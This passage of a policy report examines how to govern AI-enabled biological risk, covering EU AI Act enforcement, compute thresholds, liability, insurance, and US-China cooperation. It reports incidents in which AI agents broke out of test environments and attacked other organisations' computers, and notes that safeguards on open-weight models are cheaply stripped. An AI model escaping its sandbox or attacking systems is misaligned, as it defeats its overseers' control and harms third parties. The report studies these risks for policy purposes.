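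A company that refuses to sign the EU's code of practice must still obey the AI Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, must demonstrate compliance by other means. That probably means more work and more questions. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. An open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk either, as the news site Arab48 (2026) explains. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

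### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to correct a problem. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Under Article 101 of the Act, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

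The fixed sum exceeds the percentage-based fine for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 million could in principle owe €15 million, or 30% of its turnover, while one with a turnover of €100 billion could owe €3 billion, or 3%.

A company can also respond by leaving the EU. Suppose it makes 20% of its sales there and keeps a quarter of that revenue as profit, so its yearly EU profits equal 5% of its worldwide turnover. The maximum fine would cost it about seven months of those profits. The company would not leave to avoid one fine, but it might decide that paying is cheaper than complying. The power to take its models off the market is a stronger threat, because the company would lose all of those profits every year. If it made only 2% of its sales in the EU, the same fine would equal six years of EU profits, and it might well leave.

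In 2024 Meta withheld new image-interpreting Llama models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and their licence excluded companies and individuals based there. People elsewhere could still download them. A company that withdraws an online service from Europe can at least refuse customers there, but a model it publishes abroad can reach Europe through anyone with a copy.

### Enforcement so far

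The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two groups of requests. One group concerned safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Arab48 reports that they included Chinese companies. The Commission can therefore request information from developers that have signed nothing in Europe, though it has not announced how those companies replied.

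In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Both companies had reported incidents, as the law requires. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

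On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced any fines under these rules or ordered any model off the market.

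This record provides little evidence yet about holdouts, because the two companies under most pressure both signed the code, or about biology, because the incidents involved hacking. A biological case would be harder for the Commission to notice, because a hacked company may find signs of the attack and complain, while outsiders may not find out that a chatbot has given dangerous advice.

The cases have raised the legal question of whether the Act covers models before they are released, which matters for biological risk too. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official said the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, the Commission might have no power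 over a dangerous biological model a company used only in its own laboratories until something went wrong.

A small staff also limits enforcement of the EU AI Act. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people days before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Three civil society groups have since complained that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

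The Commission also has to consider Washington's reaction. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, recounts that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". The threat resembles China's retaliation over rare earths. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. That period ends by about February 2027.

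### Models too small for the law

The Act's computing threshold leaves out much of the biological risk. Evo 2, a large genome model released in 2025 by the Arc Institute and its partners, has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. A common rule of thumb estimates the computing used in training as six times the number of parameters times the amount of data:

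6 × (4 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (9.3 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

That is less than a quarter of the EU threshold. The Commission can designate smaller models as posing systemic risk, but only if they are general-purpose, and a model that handles only DNA may not qualify. The Act also exempts models built and released solely for scientific research.

In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report general models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A similar lower threshold for biological models would cover Evo 2 without adding duties for ordinary chatbots. It would also cover many harmless models, so it makes more sense as a trigger for a basic test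 than for a licence.

### Public purchasing

Governments buy a lot of software and can refuse to buy it from developers that don't test for biological risk. A July 2025 US order already requires federal agencies to buy language models only if they prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. A requirement to test for chemical and biological risk would be easier to define than one for ideological neutrality.

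Government purchasing rules can influence a company like Meta or xAI, which may refuse a code but still want government customers. They have less influence over a group that gives its model away, which has no government sales to lose, or over Chinese developers, who are unlikely to sell to the US government. A company could also meet the conditions in a special government edition and leave its public model unchanged. To prevent this, the conditions would have to cover every model the company releases. Some companies would then give up government sales, especially those that earn most of their money from consumers.

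### State laws and audits

Some American states have passed laws to regulate AI developers, though Congress has not. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that their AI helps people make chemical or biological weapons, and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Audit laws such as Illinois's SB 315 add an outside check on whether a company follows its published practices.

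These laws apply to large American developers, including those that reject voluntary codes. They are much weaker against foreign developers with no office or assets in the state. They also mostly leave out small developers, including those that make biological design tools.

A company is unlikely to respond by leaving Illinois, which has more than 12 million people. Complying with the law or fighting it would probably be cheaper. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so a company that objects may have the federal government's support.

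A legally required audit that checks only whether a company followed its own plan can be easy to pass if the plan is weak. An auditor who depends on the company for future work also has a reason to be lenient, a familiar problem in financial auditing. A state could reduce both problems by specifying a minimum set of biological tests and choosing the auditor itself, with the company paying.

### Liability and insurance

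Courts can make a developer pay if its carelessness contributed to an attack. Baker Botts reports that a White House task force is considering how existing liability law could apply to AI companies. Applying existing law would not require a new statute, and a company cannot avoid liability by refusing to sign a code.

Liability works best against rich companies. If an attack caused $10 billion in damage and the developer had $50 million, victims could recover at most 0.5% of their losses from it, and the developer would have little financial reason to worry about the rest. A larger company could try to get the same protection by putting a risky model into a subsidiary with few assets. Victims would also have to show that the model made a difference, which is hard when the attacker could have found similar advice elsewhere, and harder still if the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private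 computer and left no records.

Compulsory insurance would partly solve the problem of developers that cannot pay for the harm they cause. A company would need cover before releasing a powerful model, and the insurer could demand tests and charge careless companies more. The United States has required nuclear plant operators to carry insurance since 1957. A shared fund covers larger accidents, and the law limits what the industry must pay.

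But insurers have no past AI-enabled biological attacks to base a price on. If the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss is one in 10,000, the average annual cost is $1 million. If the chance is one in 1,000, the cost is $10 million, and nobody can say which figure is closer. Some insurers have responded to this kind of uncertainty by asking for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A government would probably have to cover the largest losses itself, as it does for nuclear accidents.

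A voluntary insurance market would affect companies whose investors or business customers insist on cover. It would not affect a rich company that can bear its own losses or a volunteer group that nobody asks to have insurance. If one country made insurance compulsory, a developer could move abroad, so the rule would have to apply to sales in that country as well as to companies based there.

### Chips and cloud computing

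Most developers rent computing power or buy advanced chips from a few suppliers, so governments could make access depend on following the rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), describes how this might work. Sellers would check their customers' identities, a registry would record where chips go, and export controls would keep chips from buyers who refuse the rules. Some chips might have built-in limits on how much training they could do. Several of the plan's contributors are campaigners who want a way to pause advanced AI, and they concede that the hardware controls in particular are not ready.

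This approach could work against a company that needs a very large data centre and cannot easily go elsewhere, but it is much less useful for biological models. Training a biological model at the old US threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations would take roughly a month on about 100 leading chips of the 2023 generation, and renting them would cost perhaps $150,000 to $200,000. A cloud company has many customers of that size. It would have to ask what each one was training, and it couldn't easily check the answer.

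Developers can respond by renting computing power from a provider in another country, using Chinese chips, or training more efficiently. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that better methods will keep reducing the computing needed for a given capability, so regulators would have to keep revising any threshold. Chinese developers already face US export controls, so the threat of losing chips they cannot legally buy gives them no reason to join.

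Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to other AI developers and also sell their own models. If a rule let them refuse service to a rival on safety grounds, they could use it to block competition, so an independent body would need to review their decisions.

### Universities and other research groups

University scientists, who make many of the leading biological design tools, face hardly any of these commercial pressures. A laboratory that publishes a free model has no sales to lose and little money for a court to take. Its members depend on grants, publications and the respect of colleagues, so funders, journals and other scientists have more influence over them than a market regulator does.

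In March 2024, protein designers including David Baker, whose institute later released RFdiffusion3, published community commitments. Signatories promised to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, assess the risks of their tools, report troubling practices and buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. More than 170 scientists have signed. The DNA promise is the most useful because it is specific and a university could verify it from purchase records. The others rely on each scientist's judgement, and signatories face no formal penalty for breaking them.

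Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect people, other animals and plants from its training data so that the model would be worse at designing such viruses. They did this voluntarily, and a team with different views could have included the data.

Funders could make such choices a condition of a grant, requiring the team to assess a model before releasing it, leave out specified data or give only verified researchers access to the most sensitive version. The new US screening policy already uses grants this way for DNA purchases. A scientist who objected could look for private or foreign money, so the main funders would need similar terms.

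The US government has so far chosen not to use this power over most biological models. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the government's July 2026 policy on high-risk research covers plans to make or modify a dangerous agent, including one first designed on a computer, but excludes most purely computational work. A funded scientist can therefore build and publish a design tool without falling under the policy, which applies only when someone plans to make a prohibited agent in a laboratory.

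There is a case for this limit, since computer models speed up a great deal of useful research, their designs often fail in the laboratory, and a broad ban would be hard to define. But someone may build a dangerous agent from one of these designs in a place where the US policy doesn't apply, and by then the American funder can no longer influence how the model was released. Requiring an assessment before release would address much of this problem without prohibiting the research.

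Journals also have some influence, but they tend to push scientists towards openness. In May 2024, Nature published AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of proteins and other molecules, without its code. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest because they could not check the results. The company released the code that November and gave academics the parameters on request. For the riskiest biological models, journals could accept this kind of controlled access as meeting their rules, so that reviewers could test the claims without the authors having to publish everything. Authors who disagreed could still post their paper and model online, so this would mostly affect scientists who need journal publication for their careers.

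### Shared testing

All these approaches would be easier to use if developers could meet several governments' requirements with a single examination. Suppose five countries each want 30 days to examine a model before release. If they work one after another, the developer waits 150 days. If they work at the same time, it waits 30 days but must support five teams of examiners. With one shared examination, it would wait 30 days and support one team. Small developers would benefit most because they have few staff to spare. Sharing would also help governments, since few countries have the people to run expert biological evaluations.

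Chemical companies already have such an arrangement. Since 1981, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have had to accept one another's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed agreed methods and a national authority inspects it. Each government still decides whether to allow the chemical. The OECD estimates that the system saves more than €300 million a year. Several countries outside the OECD, including India and South Africa, have also joined the system. They had to meet the common standard, and in return many markets now accept their laboratories' results.

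AI testing is still far from a system in which countries accept each other's results. Ten governments, counting the EU as one, formed an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The network has run joint tests to compare methods, and in December 2025 it changed its name to refer to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. China is not a member. The network does not issue a result that all its members must accept, so a developer that passes a test in one country may have to be tested again in another.

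The US part of the system depends on voluntary cooperation. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give early versions of their models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024. xAI had refused two-thirds of the EU code, so its agreement suggests that some companies find private testing easier to accept than public rules.

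In June President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of advanced models. PPC Land reports that a draft gave the government 90 days, but the final version cut this to 30 after industry objected. Trump had cancelled an earlier signing because he didn't want to endanger the US lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, links the order to fears about cyberattacks, so it is unclear how much attention biology will get.

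*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by August the US government had a testing framework but had not published it, and that smaller developers were unhappy. The government has good reasons to keep biological test questions secret, because they could help an attacker and developers could train their models to pass. But it could publish what it tests for, how it scores the results and what a developer must do after failing. Without that information, other countries have no basis for accepting an American result, and a company that has stayed out cannot tell what joining would involve.

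Shared testing could persuade developers that refuse because of cost, delay or conflicting demands. It would not persuade a company that objects to any outside control, and an open-weight developer would have to accept the test before release. Institutes could start with a free biological test for university teams and small companies, which have the least money for testing and make many of the tools that the EU threshold does not cover.

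## Where can the United States and China cooperate?

China is outside the international network of AI safety institutes, and the United States objects to the UN having any say over AI. A framework could begin without one of them, but it would leave out much of the AI it was meant to govern. American companies develop most of the leading closed models. China Daily, citing the *International AI Safety Report*, reports that Chinese developers produced 24.2% of the world's notable AI models in 2024. In some cases, Chinese open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed models.

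The two countries also have about 58% of the companies that sell gene-length DNA. If none of them screened orders, screening by every other company would cover only about 42% of suppliers, too few to achieve much in the Institute for Progress's model.

### Why both governments fear terrorists

Each government can deter the other from a biological attack by threatening to retaliate. Such threats don't work on a small group with no territory to defend, or on a person nobody can identify. A contagious disease could spread to both countries wherever the attacker released it, so each government has a reason to care about the other's safeguards.

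The attacker may also be an insider. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent them.

Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, argues that the common interest extends to open-weight models, because they put every country at risk and no country owns them. However, limits on publishing them would fall heavily on Chinese companies, which release many of the leading ones, while identity checks for online services would mostly affect American companies. A deal on AI models would therefore need to include both measures, or one side would see it as a way to slow its industry.

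### What Chinese and Western experts have agreed

Track II dialogues are talks between non-governmental experts from different countries, held alongside official diplomacy. NTI has one on biosecurity with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), which is formally non-governmental but has close links to China's foreign ministry. In February 2026 the co-chairs, Jaime Yassif of NTI and Dai Huaicheng of CACDA, signed NTI and CACDA's *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*. They asked the international community to:

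- make it a shared priority to stop non-state actors from misusing biology
- assess new biological risks together, including those from AI
- invest in biosecurity, including technical guardrails for AI tools used in biology
- pursue mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers, in line with each country's laws
- support experts in writing joint standards for the oversight of dual-use research
- develop frameworks against mirror life
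- train the next generation of biosecurity leaders

Mirror life means organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in all known life. Nobody has made such an organism, but scientists fear that immune systems might not recognise one. Yassif and Dai agreed that nobody should ever create mirror life.

Governments could act on the screening request soonest, because they can write it into law. Letting each country follow its own practices makes the request easier to accept, but buyers could exploit differences between the two countries' rules. The co-chairs were much vaguer on AI and did not ask for any particular test or limit on release.

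A group of AI scientists was more specific two months later, at the fifth meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, the last two from Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded the dialogues in 2023. Tsinghua AIR, the university's AI institute, published the participants' statement in English and in an official Chinese translation in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

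The signatories think AI is quickly giving terrorist groups and lone individuals abilities that once required a state's resources. They say that the leading AI countries, "the US and China in particular", have a special responsibility to coordinate. For biology, they recommend several measures:

- Developers and governments should limit the most dangerous biological capabilities and datasets to verified users until wider defences improve.
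- Developers of closed models should strengthen refusals, identity checks and monitoring.
- Developers of open-weight models should keep the most dangerous biological knowledge out of their training data.
- Each leading AI country should build its own capacity to test models for uplift, with early access for officials when a model may be dangerous.
- Governments should coordinate on mandatory DNA screening as "an immediate priority".

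They concede that filtering the training data won't be a lasting solution by itself. They also expect AI-enabled cyberattacks to come before biological misuse, so they want a legal compact for cyberattacks that sets when developers must test a model and delay its release. They did not ask for a similar compact for biology.

Their evidence on biology is stronger for written tests than for laboratory work, where they claim only that mid-2025 models could help non-experts with some steps.

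The English and Chinese versions of the London statement also differ slightly. In the English version, states should "commit to prevention efforts", while in the Chinese version they should commit to working together to prevent the threats. Scientists can leave this difference unresolved, but government negotiators would have to settle it.

Neither the February nor the April statement binds a government. But CACDA is so close to China's foreign ministry that it probably would not have signed a public call for mandatory screening if Beijing strongly opposed it. NTI has no comparable link to the Trump administration, so its signature is weaker evidence of US policy.

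### Two accounts of one agreement

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

US and Chinese teams discussed AI again during trade consultations in September 2026, and had "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, after Xi visited Washington, both governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts.

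| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text did not use it. The two passages match in substance, and neither mentions biology or chemistry or defines an incident.

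On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, and that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance it.

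Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. The next day Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

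The leaders discussed AI in November, but it isn't clear whether their meeting was the promised exchange. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue that month. Even so, Trump's remark was a change from September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead.

### What could an incident channel do about biology?

An incident channel needs rules about who sends a warning, when and to whom. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

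Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make major AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country warns the other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

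These ideas suit biological misuse poorly, because a warning is most useful before any harm has occurred. Suppose an American AI company blocks a user who seems to be in China and to want help with a dangerous virus. The company may tell the FBI, but no federal law generally requires it to. If the FBI passed the conversation to China, doing so would reveal what the model could do and how its safeguards work. The user might also be an innocent scientist, whom Chinese police could then detain.

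A warning about a refused DNA order would be simpler. The supplier already has the customer's name, a delivery address and the sequence, and it can describe the kind of danger without revealing anything about an AI model. A warning could still harm an innocent customer, so the two governments would need to agree on what police may do with the customer's name.

The channel might also fail when relations are bad. China suspended cooperation on illegal drugs in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and the two countries did not agree to resume it until November 2023. Both governments also want to stop the private groups that traffic drugs, so a common enemy does not guarantee the channel will stay open.

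### Chinese guidance and Chinese law

Chinese policy already treats terrorist use of AI as a danger, but the documents that describe the danger most directly are not binding.

| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021 | Binding | Approval or registration of riskier biotechnology research, controls on listed materials and a ban on biological weapons |
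| Interim measures on generative AI, in force since 2023 | Binding | Duties on companies that offer AI services to the public in China |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Guidance | Categories of AI risk, with suggested countermeasures |
| AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | Voluntary | Promises by 17 companies to test their models |

The framework, drafted under the guidance of China's internet regulator, warns that terrorists and extremists could use AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that existing controls could then fail. The first version, from 2024, advised developers to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training material, which is close to what the scientists in London recommended for open-weight models. The advice is not legally binding on Chinese companies.

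China's Biosecurity Law has penalties, but it regulates laboratories, materials and research projects, and has no rule written for biological design tools. The generative AI measures do regulate models, though officials wrote them mainly to control the chatbot content that reaches the Chinese public. They cover services offered to people in China, so they don't apply to a model that someone downloads and runs in another country. Developers of Chinese open-weight models therefore largely choose which safeguards apply to the users foreign governments worry about most.

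Chinese law is stricter than US federal law on reporting illegal use of AI. A provider of a public AI service that finds someone using it for illegal activity must act against the user, keep records and report the case to the authorities. China therefore already has part of the domestic reporting system that Triolo considers necessary, while the United States has only state laws and voluntary reports.

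### The Tianjin guidelines

The *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* should have been easy for the United States and China to agree on. China proposed a code of conduct for biologists under the BWC in 2015 and developed the idea with Pakistan. Tianjin University then worked on it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in the United States, and the InterAcademy Partnership. Scientists from about 20 countries helped write the final text, completed in 2021, and the Partnership endorsed it.

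The guidelines are ten principles that universities, companies and governments can use to write their own codes. They cover ethics, compliance with the law, responsible research, respect for study participants, risk management during projects, training, careful publication, public engagement, the duties of institutions and international cooperation. A scientist following them would consider possible misuse before starting a project and again before publishing the results. The guidelines are voluntary, carry no penalties and contain no rules specific to AI.

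In August 2026, BWC members argued over a sentence in their draft report that referred to the guidelines. The draft said "acknowledge", though according to CBW Events an earlier version had said "endorse". The United States proposed deleting the sentence. Iran suggested that members only "take note" of the guidelines, while Russia signalled some disagreement with the United States. China replied that it could not accept wording weaker than "acknowledge".

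"Endorse" would express approval, "take note" would express no opinion, and "acknowledge" falls somewhere between them. None of the three would have bound any scientist or government. The United States had supported the guidelines in 2022, and an American university had helped to write them, so their content does not easily explain the proposed deletion. Washington may have objected to giving a Chinese initiative more standing, but CBW Events does not record a reason. China had already given up "endorse" and may have seen any further retreat as a humiliation.

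The guidelines are a success for cooperation among scientists. Weiwen Zhang, from the centre at Tianjin University that led the work, later signed the expert statement on AI and biology that NTI published, alongside American and British specialists. Disagreement began when governments had to decide how much credit to give the guidelines in an official document. Diplomats could avoid some of that disagreement by adopting the useful principles directly, without naming a city or a country, but both governments would have to be willing to give up the credit.

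### Would a narrow agreement be worth having?

A narrow agreement would cover only misuse by non-state actors. Each government would regulate its own DNA suppliers and AI developers, and the two would warn each other about private groups. The agreement would exclude chips, military AI and state weapons programmes. Supporters can cite the February and April statements, which both focus on non-state actors, and the September announcement, which gives officials a place to meet.

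Export controls are the most immediate threat to such an agreement. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports. Beijing could demand weaker chip controls in return for cooperation on biosecurity, or suspend that cooperation to retaliate. The US-China trade truce also expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

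The best protection against either country withdrawing is to choose measures that the other would still want. Screening orders for synthetic DNA qualifies because it makes an attack at home harder and requires no advanced chips. An agreement to exchange warnings does not, because it stops working as soon as one side stops sending them.

Suspicion of state programmes is harder to put aside. The US State Department has questioned for years whether China complies with the BWC, and China accuses the United States of hiding military biological work. Both governments deny the accusations. American critics could say that an agreement aimed at terrorists lets China look responsible without answering questions about its own laboratories, and Chinese critics could say the same of the United States.

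That is a good reason not to call the agreement a test of either state's compliance with the BWC, but a weaker reason to refuse it. A government that suspects its rival of a secret programme still needs protection from terrorists, and rejecting DNA screening would reveal nothing about the programme. But the boundary between state and private work can be unclear. If a private laboratory is secretly working for a ministry, that government has a reason to ignore warnings about it.

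Officials also worry that detailed test results would show a rival where a model is strong and how its safeguards fail. Bessent said after the summit that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An official who believes this will not want to help Chinese developers improve their models, even for the sake of safety.

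Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, according to VOA. If he is right, a broad agreement on AI and biology is unrealistic for now. But he thought dialogue could still help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

### Steps that need little trust

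The steps in this table are in rough order of how much trust they require.

| Step | What a government reveals | What it has to trust the other side to do |
|---|---|---|
| Require DNA screening at home | Its published law | Nothing |
| Name contact points and send test messages | An office and a telephone number | Answer |
| Compare testing methods | How it designs and scores harmless tests | Describe its own methods honestly |
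| Warn about refused DNA orders | A customer's name and a broad category of risk | Investigate fairly |
| Share detailed results for a model | The model's abilities and weaknesses | Not exploit them |
| Share intelligence about a suspected group | Clues to how it obtained the information | Protect its sources |

The two governments could begin with DNA screening by passing separate laws with the same minimum requirements. Without a joint text to negotiate, they could avoid an argument like the one over the Tianjin guidelines. Each could publish its rules and a list of approved screening systems. Agreed test orders for harmless sequences that a screening system should flag would then show whether suppliers in both countries were complying. Suppliers would face the same duty in the two largest national markets, which would address the complaint that careful companies lose business to careless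 ones.

Contact points between the United States and China are inexpensive, and regular test messages would show, before an emergency, whether anyone answers. Their staff should include people who understand biology, because a diplomat or cyber specialist may not recognise that a warning about a virus is urgent.

Officials could compare testing methods by using the harmless tasks that researchers already substitute for dangerous ones. The chemical weapons treaty provides a small precedent. The OPCW's working group on AI met in Shanghai in June 2025, hosted by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which helped found the alliance that coordinates Chinese companies' safety commitments. The OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025) records that Michael Kuiper of Google DeepMind led the discussion of software that plans chemical synthesis. His group suggested that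 the laboratory testing of AI's designs might be a good stage at which to monitor misuse. Neither the discussion nor its publication required anyone to disclose a company's secrets.

The two governments could start warning each other about refused orders once the contact points had proved reliable. They might begin with cases where a supplier has confirmed that the customer used a false identity, since those are less likely to involve an honest scientist.

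Goldsmith goes further and says the United States should not rule out exchanging intelligence with China on biological risks from open-weight models. That could be valuable if either country discovered an actual plot. Routine exchanges would require more trust than the two governments have, because even a true warning can show a rival how the sender got the information.

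## What protects everyone else if some actors never join?

The hardest case for any framework is an open-weight model from a developer that has not joined any agreement. Customers can leave a careless DNA supplier, and regulators can fine a company or bar it from a market. But once a model's weights are published, people can run it without the developer's help, so pressure on the developer no longer affects them.

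### Why joining later doesn't help

People can download, copy and pass on a published model indefinitely, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). If the developer's government joined a framework a year after the release, it could order the developer to take the files down and ask other websites to do the same. Casual users would find the model harder to get, but everyone who had already downloaded it would still have a working copy. The new duties would apply only to the developer's next model. The old one could become more useful over time, because users can train it further and connect it to newer software.

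Developers can forbid harmful uses in a licence, but they have little power to enforce it. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

Refusals built into the model are not much stronger. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says her team found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" to remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Some users wouldn't need to remove them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* measures how often models refuse dangerous biology questions. The most cautious model refused almost all of them, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

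### A head start of about four months

Closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, are still the most capable overall. If a closed model reaches a dangerous ability first, everyone else has some time to prepare before an open-weight model catches up.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated how far open-weight models trail the leading models in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026). They used an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or six when they required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright. Epoch's previous estimate, for January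 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The true gap may be longer. Edwards and Emberson note that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that companies sometimes hold back their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as long as public benchmarks show, which would make it closer to eight months.

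Newer figures cover narrower skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 test of reasoning about furniture assembly, in which open-weight models were about seven months behind. It also lists an October estimate that they were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a cyber gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups use different tests, so their results don't establish whether the cyber gap is still shrinking.

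None of these figures measures biology or chemistry, where a model might be further behind or not behind at all. Refusals also make comparisons difficult. According to *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, the open-weight model GLM-5.1 did best on biology tasks that RAND gave to AI agents, but Anthropic's models refused most of them, so the test could not show how capable those models were. Many specialised biological design tools offer no head start, because their developers publish them straight away.

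A head start of a few months might be long enough to update DNA-screening software, but it is probably too short to develop a vaccine. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised its first vaccine against the virus that December, which was unusually fast. The head start is therefore most useful to governments that have already begun to build their defences.

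### What a developer can do before release

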